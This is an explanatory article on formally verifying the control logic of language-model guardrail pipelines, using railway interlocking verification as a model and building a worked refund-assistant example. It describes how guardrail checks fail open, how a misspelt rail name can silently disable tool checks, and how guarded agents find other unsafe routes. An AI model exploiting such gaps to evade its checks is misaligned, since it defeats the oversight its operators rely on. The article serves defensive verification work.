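# Model checking the control logic of language model guardrail pipelines

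## What is a guardrail pipeline, and what is model checking?

A guardrail pipeline is the software around a language model that decides what reaches the model, what leaves it and which tools run on its behalf. A company that offers customers a chatbot or an AI agent usually places checks before and after the model and writes rules for what happens when a check finds a problem. Many of the checks are themselves learned models, and nobody can predict exactly which messages they will get wrong. The rules are ordinary code with ordinary bugs. For example, the programmer may forget a branch, or the code may treat an error as approval or stop a reply only after it has been sent.

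Model checking is an automatic method for finding mistakes of that ordinary kind. An engineer describes a system as a set of states with permitted steps between them and writes down a property that should always hold. A program then checks the property in every state the system can reach. Engineers have used model checking on circuits, communication protocols and railway interlockings, the control systems that let a signal clear only when it is safe. Unlike an interlocking, a guardrail pipeline contains learned components, but the code that acts on their outputs is small, and model checking might apply to that code.

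### One message through a pipeline

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, is a convenient example because developers write its rules in a small dedicated language, Colang. The paper *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes the toolkit's runtime as a proxy between the user and the language model. In that first version, moderation consisted of two checks, one on the user's message and one on the reply, and the user received the reply only after both had passed. The current version has five kinds of check, or "rails": input, retrieval, dialog, execution and output (NVIDIA, *Guardrail Types*).

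Suppose a customer of an online shop writes "Please cancel order 123". The input rails act first. They can let the message through, reject it or alter it, for instance by masking a phone number. If the shop's assistant looks things up in a knowledge base, retrieval rails filter the passages before they enter the model's prompt. For the dialog rails, the runtime then has a language model reduce the message to a short standard phrase, called its canonical form (here perhaps "request cancellation"). If the developer has written a rule for that phrase, the rule determines the next step; otherwise the language model picks one. Execution rails govern the tool call that cancels the order. Output rails inspect the reply, and whatever they pass goes to the customer.

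The tool call is the step that changes something in the world. NeMo has an experimental engine, IORails, that checks each call before the shop's own software receives it. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* explains that the call must name a tool the developer declared, and its arguments must fit that tool's schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted fields. IORails therefore blocks a call to an undeclared `delete_database`. If a call passes, the shop's software runs the tool and sends the result back with its next request. Another rail then checks that the result belongs to an earlier call, but does not check the result for harmful content. A model response that consists only of tool calls skips the output rails for text, so which checks run depends on what the model produced.

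Every rail in NeMo is a Colang "flow", a short script. The body of the flow that checks a user's message, as NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* prints it, has four lines:

```
$allowed = execute self_check_input

if not $allowed
  bot refuse to respond
  stop
```

The first line runs the `self_check_input` action, which prompts a language model to answer yes if the user's message should be blocked and no if it should pass. The action converts yes to false and no to true. If the result is false, the bot gives its standard refusal and `stop` ends the processing, so the main model never receives the message. A developer can list several such checks, which run in the listed order until one of them blocks the message.

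### The classifier and the code that acts on it

Those four lines contain two different things. The first is the guard classifier, the learned model that labels a prompt, a reply or a tool call as acceptable or not. The example uses a general language model with a prompt, but developers often use a specialised model, such as NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), a four-billion-parameter network fine-tuned from Google's Gemma to return "safe" or "unsafe". In NVIDIA's own tests, it labelled prompts with an accuracy of 85 or 86 percent on three public benchmarks. It also labelled as unsafe 6 percent of 5,188 questions about documents, all of which NVIDIA assumed to be harmless. A developer can make a classifier refuse fewer harmless users by letting more harmful requests through, or the reverse, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces a competing classifier, describes the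 design of such models as a balance between these two errors.

The other part is the control logic: the `if`, the refusal, the `stop`, and the list that orders the checks. Anyone can read it, and it has no accuracy rate. It does the same thing every time the check returns the same result.

NeMo has only recently drawn a clean line between the two. Its checks used to return a bare true or false, and whether "true" meant safe or meant blocked varied from check to check, with a separate setting to translate. Under the newer scheme in NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* a check must return an explicit decision to allow, to block or to transform the text, and the flow alone determines what to do about it. (The newer examples also end with `abort` where the older ones have `stop`.)

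A check's verdict is what it returns. The control logic must handle four verdicts: allow, block, error, and nothing yet. A transformed text counts as allowed, with changes. It is easy to write code that handles only the first two, but the other two are common enough. A self-check that runs on a reasoning model can use up its token limit, 1,024 by default, on reasoning and return an empty answer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how a sensitive tool call can wait for a person's approval. The verdict is "nothing yet" throughout the wait, which can be long because the developer may store the paused run and resume it much later.

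### Aborts, tripwires and broken checks

An abort is the stop that should follow a block verdict. A missed abort is one that never happens, or happens too late to prevent the effect. OpenAI's tools build their aborts from tripwires, which are true-or-false flags that a check sets when it detects a violation. According to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, a raised flag makes the library throw an exception, which blocks execution unless the developer has chosen to suppress it. In OpenAI's example for agents, a small language model checks whether a customer is asking for help with maths homework, one line of code copies the result into the flag, and the library halts the run if the flag is set.

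The harder design choice is what to do when a check breaks. A pipeline fails open if it proceeds when a check gives an error or no answer, and fails closed if it stops. OpenAI's Guardrails library fails open by default. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, if a check cannot run, for example because the configuration names a nonexistent model, the library reports that the tripwire did not fire and continues. A misspelt model name can therefore disable a check while every message appears to pass it. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode", which is a poor name because a fail-safe railway signal shows red when it breaks. Developers can turn on a stricter mode that raises an exception instead.

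Failing open can be reasonable. If the classifier's provider has an outage, a pipeline that fails closed goes down too, and for a recipe assistant that may be worse than letting unchecked messages through. For an agent that does security work, OpenAI advises failing closed whenever a review times out. NeMo's IORails engine also fails closed. It gives the user one message when a check breaks and another when a check blocks the request, so that the calling software can tell which requests are worth retrying.

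The choice matters less than whether the code carries it out, and the code has not always done so. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 list several corrections. The software had been counting a check as a success when it could not parse the content-safety model's response, and one server endpoint had been returning a pass for checks that could not run on the messages supplied. The tool-calling rails still have a further problem. If the developer mistypes the name of a rail, NeMo falls back to its older engine and runs none of the new engine's configured tool rails, with only a warning in a log. No classifier misjudged anything in these cases, so even a perfect one would not have helped.

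Mistakes like these depend on which events happen, in what order, and on what happened before. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that tests agents' tool calls against formal policies, therefore treats guardrailing as control over state transitions. Whether an agent may issue a refund can depend on the state of the account, the agent's earlier actions and whether it has already tried to issue the refund. Model checking also treats a system as a set of states and the transitions between them.

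### States, steps and exhaustive search

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis independently in France, developed model checking in the early 1980s. Before that, verifying a program mostly meant writing a mathematical proof by hand, which was slow for small programs and impractical for large ones. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009), their 2007 Turing Award lecture, describes how an automatic search replaced the handwritten proof.

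A state is the value of every variable at one moment. A transition is a permitted step from one state to the next. A model consists of the states, a starting state, the transitions, and a list of the basic facts that are true in each state.

A simple example is a program with two variables. The verdict of a single check is *none*, *allow* or *block*, and the reply is *held* or *sent*, which makes six states. The program starts with the verdict at *none* and the reply *held*. While the verdict is *none*, the next step may change it to *allow* or *block*, or leave it as it is. Once the verdict is *allow* or *block*, it never changes. The program sends the reply when the verdict is *allow*.

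| State | Verdict | Reply | Possible next states | Reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | held | 1, 2, 3 | yes (start) |
| 2 | allow | held | 4 | yes |
| 3 | block | held | 3 | yes |
| 4 | allow | sent | 4 | yes |
| 5 | none | sent | 4, 5, 6 | no |
| 6 | block | sent | 6 | no |

The program should never reach state 6, where the reply has gone out although the check blocked it. To find out whether it can, a model checker starts at state 1 and adds every state one step away, which gives it states 2 and 3. From those it reaches state 4. The next round finds no new states, so the search ends. Because state 6 is not among the four reachable states, "No blocked reply has gone out" is an invariant, a property that holds in every reachable state. This result covers runs of any length, including endless ones, even though the checker examined only four states.

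Now suppose the programmer wrote the condition for sending as "the verdict is not *block*" instead of "the verdict is *allow*". The two conditions differ when the verdict is "none", which is easy to miss if you have only two verdicts in mind. The program may now send the reply before any verdict has arrived, which takes it from state 1 to state 5. If a block arrives later, the program moves to state 6. The checker reports the sequence 1, 5, 6 as a counterexample, which shows the programmer how the failure happens. Clarke and his co-authors remark that some people use model checking just for its counterexamples.

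A test might not have found the mistake. When a tester sends a harmful message, the check blocks it and the test passes as long as the verdict arrives before the program reaches the line that sends the reply. On a quiet test machine, this may happen every time, in which case a thousand tests would only repeat states 1 and 3. The model checker follows the step from state 1 to state 5 because the rules permit it, regardless of how likely that timing is.

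The search is exhaustive only for the model. The counterexample is a false alarm if something the model leaves out prevents the real program from sending before a verdict. The checker will also miss any errors caused by a step that the real program has and the model lacks.

### Properties in words and in symbols

Engineers sort most properties into two kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. They state both kinds precisely in temporal logic, which adds a few symbols for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not".

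"No blocked reply ever goes out" is a safety property:

> G ¬(block ∧ sent)

G means "at every moment from now on", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". So the formula means that there is never a moment when the verdict is *block* and the reply has gone out. It has the same form as a classic requirement on concurrent programs, that two processes are never both in a section of code that only one may use at a time.

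"Every message eventually gets a decision" is a liveness property:

> F (allow ∨ block)

F means "now or at some later moment" and ∨ means "or". Even the correct version of the toy program violates this property, because the check in state 1 may return nothing and the program may stay in state 1 forever. The counterexample is a loop. A safety violation ends at a bad state, but a liveness violation has to be an endless run in which the good thing never happens, and in a finite model it always shows up as a path into a loop. One remedy is a time limit after which the program treats silence as a block, that is, fails closed. Another is to assume that every check eventually answers, but then the proof depends on a reliable network connection.

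A natural third requirement is that an abort follows every block:

> G (block ⇒ F abort)

The arrow means "if … then". This formula is weaker than it looks because F sets no deadline. A program that aborts an hour after the reply went out still satisfies it. Replacing F with X, "at the next step", sets a strict deadline. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to require verification directly after every tool call: G(tool_call ⇒ X verify_output). For aborts, the first formula is often better because it includes the effect to be prevented, so an abort that comes too late violates it.

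One more basic symbol is U, for "until". The formula (¬sent) U allow requires that no reply goes out until the check has allowed it, and also that the check eventually allows it. When the check blocks a message, *allow* never becomes true, so a program that correctly sends nothing violates the formula. To express only the first requirement, the formula must also accept the case where no reply ever goes out.

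Translating an English requirement into a formula with the same meaning is a known weak spot. Dantas and his co-authors reviewed 38 studies on the safety of language model agents and identified specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. These figures may not carry over, because a planning language is not a temporal logic and models have been improving quickly. But a temporal logic formula can also be well formed and still express the wrong requirement.

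The formulas so far belong to linear temporal logic (LTL). Each describes a single run, and a model satisfies it if all the model's runs do. Computation tree logic (CTL) can also express that something is possible. It puts A ("on every path from here") or E ("on some path from here") in front of the time symbols. The formula AG EF start requires that the system can return to the start from any state it can reach, which no LTL formula can express. For a pipeline, this would rule out a conversation that gets stuck with no way to accept another message.

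The tutorial for NuSMV, a model checker that handles such formulas, has a similarly small example, with one variable for requests and another that is either *ready* or *busy*. Its property, AG(request -> AF state = busy), means that whenever a request comes in, the system will be busy at that moment or later. The model doesn't specify when requests arrive, so the checker covers both cases, a request and no request, at every step. A modeller can leave any input open in this way, and the proof then holds for whatever values the input takes.

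For an LTL property, the checker negates the formula and turns the result into an automaton, a small machine that accepts exactly the runs that break the property. It then runs the automaton alongside the model and looks for a loop that both permit. Such a loop is a counterexample, and the property holds if there is none.

The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of states, but that number grows very fast because every combination of the parts' states can be a state of the whole. A system with *n* parts of *m* states each may have *mⁿ* states. Specialists call this the state explosion problem, and much of the research since the 1980s has gone into containing it, using compact ways to store large sets of states and simplified models that leave out detail. Ten checks with four possible verdicts each give 4¹⁰ combinations, slightly over a million, which is about the size that Clarke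 and his co-authors in 2009 thought manageable by plain enumeration. A classifier with four billion parameters would be far too large to model in full, but the model can represent it as a variable with four values, which multiplies the number of states by four.

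## How are railway interlockings verified?

An interlocking controls the equipment that lets trains move, and it grants a signaller's request for a route only if that is safe. A route is a path through a station from one signal to another. The equipment includes signals, points (the movable rails at a junction, also called switches) and detectors that report whether a section of track is clear or occupied. In *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs*, Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2022) name two aims that all signalling systems share. Trains must not collide, and points must not move under a train, which could derail it.

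In the earliest interlockings, pulling the lever for one route mechanically locked the levers for all conflicting routes. Relays later took over this job, and then computers. *Driving Efficiency & Resilience to Human Error* (Taylor, Iliasov and colleagues, 2019) points out that the signaller used to set the route while a separate machine checked it, but a modern interlocking does both, so its designer's mistake can cause an accident even when the signaller does everything right. At Clapham in London in 1988, a train ran at high speed into the back of another because of a wiring fault in an interlocking.

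### The control loop

British Rail and two suppliers developed Solid State Interlocking (SSI) in the 1980s. It is still the most common computer-based interlocking on British main lines, and Belgium uses it too. The core program is the same everywhere. For each site, engineers add "geographic data", which despite its name is a program made of if-then rules. The system repeats three steps for as long as it runs:

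1. It reads its inputs, such as the track detectors and the positions of the points.
2. It computes the responses.
3. It sends commands to the signals and points.

The rules for the second step differ at every site, and Iliasov and his co-authors verify these rules. Separate safety arguments about the hardware and wiring cover the other two steps. A guardrail pipeline similarly collects verdicts, chooses an action and carries it out.

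*Verification of railway interlocking systems* (Busard, Cappart et al., 2015) explains how SSI handles a request at Namêche, a small Belgian station. The interlocking checks that no other route has reserved the points and track sections that the new route needs. It then commands the points to move, compares their reported positions with its commands, and turns the signal green. It also locks each segment of the route until the train has left it. A tester can easily find a condition missing from a single request, but mistakes that appear only when several requests overlap are much harder to find because there are too many combinations to try by hand.

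### Searching the reachable states

Busard and his co-authors therefore used the model checker NuSMV to try the combinations. They wrote a translator that turns a station's SSI data into a NuSMV model, and added two simulated trains and a simulated signaller who requests routes one at a time. The trains obey the signals, but may wait at a green one for any length of time. The model of Namêche has 14 routes, 7 sets of points and 7 track detectors.

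The team wrote 132 invariants and 7 CTL formulas for this model. Some rule out accidents directly, for example by requiring that the fronts of two trains are never in the same place. Others describe the interlocking's internal workings, such as that it never sets two conflicting routes at once, or that a signal returns to red as soon as a train has passed it. The second group helps with diagnosis, since a counterexample that ends in a collision does not show which rule is at fault. To test the properties, the team put errors into the data. When they removed the lock on one segment, NuSMV found a run in which two trains travelling in opposite directions collided.

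NuSMV checked all the invariants in under 15 minutes but needed about 100 hours for the 7 CTL formulas. The team cut this to 10 hours with their own algorithms. NuSMV's standard method works backwards through the model for each formula. Each formula states that some condition holds in every reachable state, so the team's algorithms could compute the set of reachable states once and check each condition against it.

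Even so, Namêche is a small station. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, by ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026), cites a systematic study in which NuSMV and another model checker, SPIN, could handle only small railway networks because of the state explosion problem. One remedy is to delete the parts of the program that cannot affect the property being checked. *Software Model Checking of Interlocking Programs*, by James, Moller and Roggenbach, reports that researchers at Swansea University, who work with Siemens, did this for two small interlockings. On average, it cut the programs from 331 lines to 60 and from 238 to 25. Another remedy is to divide the network into smaller areas and check each separately.

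### Simulating traffic instead

Statistical model checking simulates many random runs and estimates how often a property fails, rather than visiting every state. Cappart, Limbrée and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Interlocking Systems Using Statistical Model Checking*, applied it to Braine-l'Alleud, a medium-sized Belgian station with 32 routes. Each run covered a busy day with 1,440 train movements and took about 15 seconds to compute.

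The team put six kinds of error into the station's data, one at a time, simulated 100 days for each, and detected all six. When a route request failed to lock a segment, for instance, trains collided in 91 of the 100 runs. An unnecessary condition for releasing a lock caused no accidents, but it left routes and track blocked, which the availability properties detected.

Finding errors this way is quick, but showing that there are none is a different matter. To estimate the probability of a violation to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being wrong, the team used a standard bound on the number of runs:

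> N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With both ε and δ at 0.01, this gives 26,492 runs, or about five days on one processor. Making ε ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. The bound is conservative, because if none of the 26,492 runs contains a violation, a direct calculation shows with 99 percent confidence that violations occur on fewer than about one day in 5,750. That could still mean one violation every 16 years at a single station, and a railway has many stations. The simulation also covers only normal traffic, without broken-down trains or faulty sensors. Statistical model checking is therefore a good way to find bugs in a large interlocking, but finding none is only weak evidence that the interlocking is safe.

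### Proving one update at a time

Another approach avoids listing the reachable states but still covers all of them. It asks whether the property holds at the start, and whether each possible update preserves it. In symbols, with I for the starting condition, T for the permitted steps, P for the property now and P′ for the property after the step:

> I ⇒ P  and  P ∧ T ⇒ P′

If both statements are true, P holds in every reachable state by mathematical induction, and P is called an inductive invariant. SafeCap, the tool that Iliasov and his co-authors built, works this way. It is a theorem prover rather than a model checker because it never explores the states.

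One of SafeCap's invariants concerns moving points. In plain words, an interlocking may command points to a new position only when every track section over them is clear. Taylor (2019), in the slides for the conference paper on SafeCap, gives the formula, which in more familiar notation is:

> ∀p: command(p) ≠ previous_command(p) ⇒ sections(p) ∩ occupied = ∅

For every set of points, if the commanded position has changed, no section over those points is occupied.

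The starting state satisfies the formula because no command has changed yet. The prover then checks each update in turn. Most updates don't change the commands to the points, so the formula holds automatically. For example, one rule might read "if the signaller has requested route 7 and section T1 is clear, command points P to the reverse position". This rule may change the command, so the prover must show that every section over P is clear. If T1 is the only such section, the rule's condition guarantees this. (The detector readings cannot change in the meantime, because the interlocking read them at the start of the cycle.) But if P also lies under a second section, T2, the rule does not guarantee that T2 is clear, so the proof fails and the engineer learns that the rule lacks a check on T2.

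A proof can also fail when there is no mistake. In the Belgian data, the rule for moving a set of points checks whether a lock is free but does not check the track. Other rules free the lock only after the route segments over the points are free, and free those segments only after the train has left. Together, these rules may well be safe. But the inductive step starts from *any* state that satisfies the invariant, including one where a train is standing on the points and the lock is free. From that state, the rule would move the points under the train. If the interlocking can never reach that state, the reported violation is a false alarm.

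The remedy is to add another invariant, such as "if a section over the points is occupied, their lock is not free". The new invariant must pass the same two tests, which requires the prover to check every rule that frees a lock and to assume that trains enter only on a green signal. If it passes, the prover can use it to rule out the false alarm.

The toy guardrail program from the previous section has the same problem. "No blocked reply has gone out" is true of the correct version, but it is not inductive. State 5, where the reply has gone out before any verdict, satisfies the property, but the program can move from there to state 6, which violates it. This did not affect the model checking because the program cannot reach state 5. A proof by induction needs the stronger property that a reply has gone out only if the verdict is *allow*, which rules out both states.

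### SafeCap on British railways

An early version of SafeCap covered 21 signalling principles, and Taylor and his co-authors tried it on five real layouts in 2019. It found all 14 known errors, 12 of which the team had planted. By 2021 the tool covered 55 principles, and the team had used it on 26 British interlockings, 6 of them as trials and 20 in live projects.

Iliasov and his co-authors estimate that checking about 50 invariants against about 10,000 possible updates requires proving some 500,000 small statements. An interlocking of this size may have around 2²⁰⁰⁰ states, but the number of statements grows in proportion to the size of the system, not exponentially, and each can be proved separately. In three recent projects, the whole check took between 3 and 265 seconds on a 16-core computer, although the largest needed 67 gigabytes of memory. The complexity of the code affected the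 time more than the size of the station did.

The prover failed on fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the statements that were in fact provable. For a typical interlocking, that means fewer than about 50 false reports, few enough for an engineer to go through. The team sorted the violations that SafeCap reported into four kinds:

- Errors are plain mistakes that someone has to correct.
- Vulnerabilities cannot occur at present because another part of the data prevents them, but a later change to that part could make them possible.
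- Intentional violations are deliberate exceptions, such as letting one train approach another to couple to it.
- False positives come from limitations in the way the team wrote the property.

A vulnerability is technically a false alarm too, since the current system cannot produce the violation, but engineers still want to know about it. In the 2019 trials, for example, one interlocking set routes at a neighbouring interlocking's request without doing any checks of its own. This was safe as long as the neighbour had done the checks, but anyone who later modified the neighbour might not know that the first interlocking relied on them.

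Iliasov and his co-authors do not say how many violations fell into each category, so their figures show that the method can handle real interlockings but not how many dangerous mistakes it found in live projects. The process is less automatic than the proofs, because a specialist sometimes has to adjust the properties or proof tactics to suit a project, and a signalling engineer has to interpret the results.

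A cross-industry group led by Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, has approved SafeCap for use in signalling projects. *The SafeCap trajectory* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that many commercial projects have used the tool. But in 2022 it was still advisory, used alongside manual checking and testing.

To replace some of that manual work, the team needs a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The worst outcome would be a serious error that SafeCap fails to report. The argument also depends on conditions outside the software, such as whether points shown on the plan as moving together really are wired together. The team was still writing the safety case in 2022 and has apparently not published a finished one since. *Proof Semantics of Railway Interlocking* (Laibinis, Iliasov and Romanovsky, 2025) is useful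 for the safety case because it uses the proof assistant Coq to justify the way SafeCap derives the statements it has to prove. If those statements were wrong, SafeCap could prove all of them and still miss an error. In their commercial work, Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2025) now group properties into named sets, or "dialects", to define what each verification covers.

### Finding the missing invariants

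Siemens programs its interlockings in Ladder Logic, a graphical language for industrial controllers. The Swansea researchers' tool checks these programs against about 350 safety principles. It has verified about ten interlockings, the largest with 12,000 lines and 75,000 variables, in roughly two hours each. According to James and his co-authors, it has uncovered mistakes that Siemens believes testing could not have found. The researchers had more trouble with properties that the tool could neither prove nor refute.

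The tool first tries induction. If this fails, it turns to bounded model checking, which looks for a violation within a fixed number of steps from the start. If the bounded search finds no violation, the property may be true but not inductive, or it may fail only after a longer run. Between 35 and 40 percent of the properties remained undecided in this way.

SafeCap's much lower failure rate, under 1 in 10,000, is not directly comparable with the Swansea figure, because it counts individual statements, each about one invariant and one update, while the Swansea figure counts whole properties. A property that involves thousands of updates remains unproved if the proof fails for just one of them.

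An algorithm called IC3 seems to solve the Swansea problem. It searches for the missing invariants automatically by ruling out the unreachable states that make the induction fail. H. Bryant, a master's student at Swansea, tried it on the undecided properties and found that it settled each one in less than a second.

RFI, the company that manages Italy's national rail network, is developing a general interlocking logic that engineers can configure for many stations. Cimatti, Griggio and Redondi (2024), in *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic*, first tried to check the generated C code for one station at a time with a software model checker. The configured model was too large, and a successful check would have covered only that station. They then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, together with a model checker that can handle any number of routes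 and tracks.

They tested the idea on a very simplified station, where they wanted to prove that two routes that share a track are never active together. A route can become active only when all its tracks are free, and it then locks them. The property is true, but Dafny could not prove it by induction because it had to allow for a state where route A is active although one of its tracks is marked as free. Route B, which also uses that track, could then claim it and become active too. In under a second, the model checker found the missing fact: if a track is free, no route that uses it is active. With this fact added, Dafny could prove the property, because B cannot become active while A holds a track they share. The researchers had chosen by hand which variables to give the model checker, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a full-sized logic.

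*Formal Analysis of a Railway Signaling Block Designed in AIDA* (Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a more persuasive case from industry. The team verified the component that chooses the colours of signals. When Dafny failed to prove the expected properties, they looked for the reason by hand and found real bugs. They corrected the logic, but Dafny failed again. Because a failed proof gives little indication of what is wrong, they then built a smaller model for the model checker nuXmv, a successor to NuSMV. The model kept the most relevant parts of the logic and allowed the other parts to behave in any way. nuXmv found further violations and gave a counterexample for each, which the engineers could follow step by step.

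### Why the method suits railways

The logic of an interlocking is finite and has a simple structure. SSI data contains no loops or recursion, and each block of rules runs to the end before its effects become visible to the rest of the system. A tool can therefore translate the data into a list of separate updates, which may be long but is easy to reason about. The control logic of a guardrail pipeline may have far fewer states than an interlocking, but developers often write it in a general-purpose language that has none of these restrictions.

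Railway engineers can also draw on written standards to decide what to prove. Iliasov and his co-authors consider it almost hopeless to prove directly that trains will never collide, since trains brake differently and drivers sometimes pass red signals. They instead take their invariants from the signalling principles in standards such as Network Rail's, which experts have revised over many years in the light of experience. A signalling engineer first writes each principle in ordinary English and then rewrites it in a fixed template ("for every … it holds that …"), which someone then turns into a formula.

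In 2001 the company that is now Siemens Rail Automation tried to prove an interlocking correct, but precise written requirements did not yet exist. According to the trade magazine Rail Engineer, the principles were mostly in the heads of experienced engineers, and what had seemed clear turned out to be vague. The lack of precise requirements and the difficulty of the tools made the approach commercially unviable at the time. The developer of a guardrail pipeline today is probably closer to the company's position in 2001 than to Network Rail's, and would have to write most of the properties from scratch.

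Since the late 1990s, researchers and companies have written tools that generate both the model and many of the properties to check from the track plans and tables that railway engineers already use, so the engineers do not have to build the models themselves. When the plans or tables change, the tool generates a new model to match. ter Beek and his co-authors report that the Paris transport operator RATP, the French railway company SNCF, Alstom and Siemens now routinely use model checking on interlockings.

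Busard and his co-authors deliberately took the interlocking rules from the SSI data, but the train paths and the properties from the track layout. If all of these had come from the same file, a mistake in it could have affected both the model and the properties, and NuSMV might have found nothing wrong.

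## How would a guardrail pipeline be turned into a model that can be checked?

To model a guardrail pipeline, an engineer chooses a few variables that describe it, lists the rules that change them, and leaves out everything else. Take an online shop whose customer service assistant can issue refunds by calling a tool. An input check reads each message before the language model does, and an output check reads the draft reply before the customer does. Five variables are enough to describe how the pipeline handles one message:

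- The input verdict is *none*, *allow*, *block* or *error*.
- The language model is *idle*, *working* or *done*.
- The refund has run (*yes*) or has not (*no*).
- The output verdict has the same four values as the input verdict.
- The reply is *held*, *delivered* or *refused*.

The model leaves out the text of the message and the amount of the refund. The refund variable changes to *yes* when the pipeline sends the call to the payment system, without waiting for confirmation, because the money may already be on its way. *LEANGUARD* likewise records a permitted tool call before the tool runs, so that an agent can't repeat a once-only operation while its outcome is unknown.

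Seven rules change the variables:

| Rule | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Input answer | input verdict is *none* | sets the input verdict to *allow*, *block* or *error* |
| Start | input verdict is *allow*, model is *idle* | sets the model to *working* |
| Refund | model is *working*, refund is *no* | sets the refund to *yes* |
| Draft | model is *working* | sets the model to *done* |
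| Output answer | model is *done*, output verdict is *none* | sets the output verdict to *allow*, *block* or *error* |
| Deliver | output verdict is *allow*, reply is *held* | sets the reply to *delivered* |
| Refuse | either verdict is *block* or *error*, reply is *held* | sets the reply to *refused* |

The checks and the language model may take any length of time, so a step may also change nothing while the pipeline waits for one of them. The design is sequential, since each stage waits for the one before it, and it fails closed, since an error leads to a refusal just as a block does. A pipeline that runs the input check alongside the model, or that handles errors differently, would need different rules.

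### Unconstrained verdicts

Under the first rule, the input check can return any of the three verdicts for any message, or give no answer. This is an unconstrained verdict, which the literature also calls "havoc". Ignoring everything known about the classifier, including its accuracy, makes it possible to prove properties of the pipeline without a proof about the classifier.

This approach is sound because each time the pipeline consults a classifier, it gets one of the four verdicts, and the model permits all four. If the rules match the code, every real run of the assistant therefore has a matching path in the model, with the same verdicts and effects. Any violation in the real run would also occur on that path, where the checker would find it. This holds regardless of how often the classifier errs or whether its errors are independent, and even if an attacker can choose every verdict.

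Dennis, Fisher and colleagues had already applied this idea to the decision-making programs of search-and-rescue robots, satellites and cruise control in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013). They worked out from each program which observations could reach it from outside, then had the model checker try every combination, accepting that this makes the state space large. They proved that the program never chooses an option that is bad according to its own beliefs about the world, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. A proof about the refund assistant has the same limit. It can show that no refund runs without an *allow*, but the *allow* may be wrong.

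Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, treat the whole language model this way. They declare the model in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, as a procedure that returns an action but has no body. The prover has only the type of the procedure's result to work from, so the proof must cover every action of that type. They used this method to verify PocketFlow, a very small agent framework whose interface has four kinds of action. The proof shows, for instance, that an agent can read files only inside its workspace and call only tools on an approved list, whatever actions the language model returns.

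The proof applies only if every effect on the outside world goes through the modelled interface. In the refund assistant, the language model can only request the refund or finish its draft. If the shop also gave it a general tool for running database commands, it could write a refund straight into the accounts, and the proof would still be valid but of little use. Moon and Varshney point out that the guarantee gets weaker as the interface gets broader.

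A classifier must also affect the pipeline only through its verdict, and the code that turns its raw answer into a verdict must be correct. NVIDIA's software failed to meet the second condition when it counted an unreadable answer as a success.

Unconstrained verdicts can cause false alarms. Suppose the shop adds a second input check that always agrees with the first, and one of the shop's rules is unsafe only when the two checks disagree. The checker will report that disagreement, although it never happens. The engineer can then rewrite the rule or add an assumption that the checks agree. Dennis and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions separately from the model, so anyone who relies on the proof can see them.

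The argument also fails to cover properties that require only that some run exists, rather than that something holds on *every* run. For example, the checker can confirm that a reply can be delivered in the model, but a real output check might block every reply.

### Four properties

The shop wants four things from the control logic:

1. No refund runs unless the input check has allowed the message.
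2. No reply goes out unless the output check has allowed it.
3. After a block, nothing further happens except the refusal.
4. Every run ends in a delivered reply or a refusal.

In temporal logic:

> 1. G (refunded ⇒ input = allow)
> 2. G (delivered ⇒ output = allow)
> 3. G (blocked ⇒ X ¬acted)
> 4. F (delivered ∨ refused)

Here *blocked* means either verdict is *block*, and *acted* means the latest step started the model, ran the refund, finished the draft or delivered the reply. The first two properties are invariants, so the checker can test them one state at a time. The third is about steps, so the checker has to compare the variables before and after each step. The fourth is a liveness property.

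A pipeline that refused every message would satisfy all four, so they are far from a complete description of a good assistant. Even when a guard works well, the agent it protects may not be useful. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which the guard blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

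### The reachable states

The five variables can combine in 4 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 288 ways, but a model checker that starts from state 1 reaches only 22 of them:

| State | Input verdict | Model | Output verdict | Reply | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | idle | none | held | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | allow | idle | none | held | 7 |
| 3 | block | idle | none | held | 5 |
| 4 | error | idle | none | held | 6 |
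| 5 | block | idle | none | refused | end |
| 6 | error | idle | none | refused | end |
| 7 | allow | working | none | held | 7, 7R, 8 |
| 8 | allow | done | none | held | 8, 9, 10, 11 |
| 9 | allow | done | allow | held | 12 |
| 10 | allow | done | block | held | 13 |
| 11 | allow | done | error | held | 14 |
| 12 | allow | done | allow | delivered | end |
| 13 | allow | done | block | refused | end |
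| 14 | allow | done | error | refused | end |

No refund has run in the states shown. States 7 to 14 also have a second version, 7R to 14R, in which the refund has run. Only the step from 7 to 7R leads from the first version to the second. After that, the steps are the same as in the first version, from 7R to 8R and so on.

The first property holds because the input verdict is *allow* in all eight R states. The second holds because the reply is *delivered* only in states 12 and 12R, where the output verdict is *allow*. For the third, the checker looks at the steps that leave a blocked state (3 to 5, 10 to 13 and 10R to 13R), each of which only refuses the reply.

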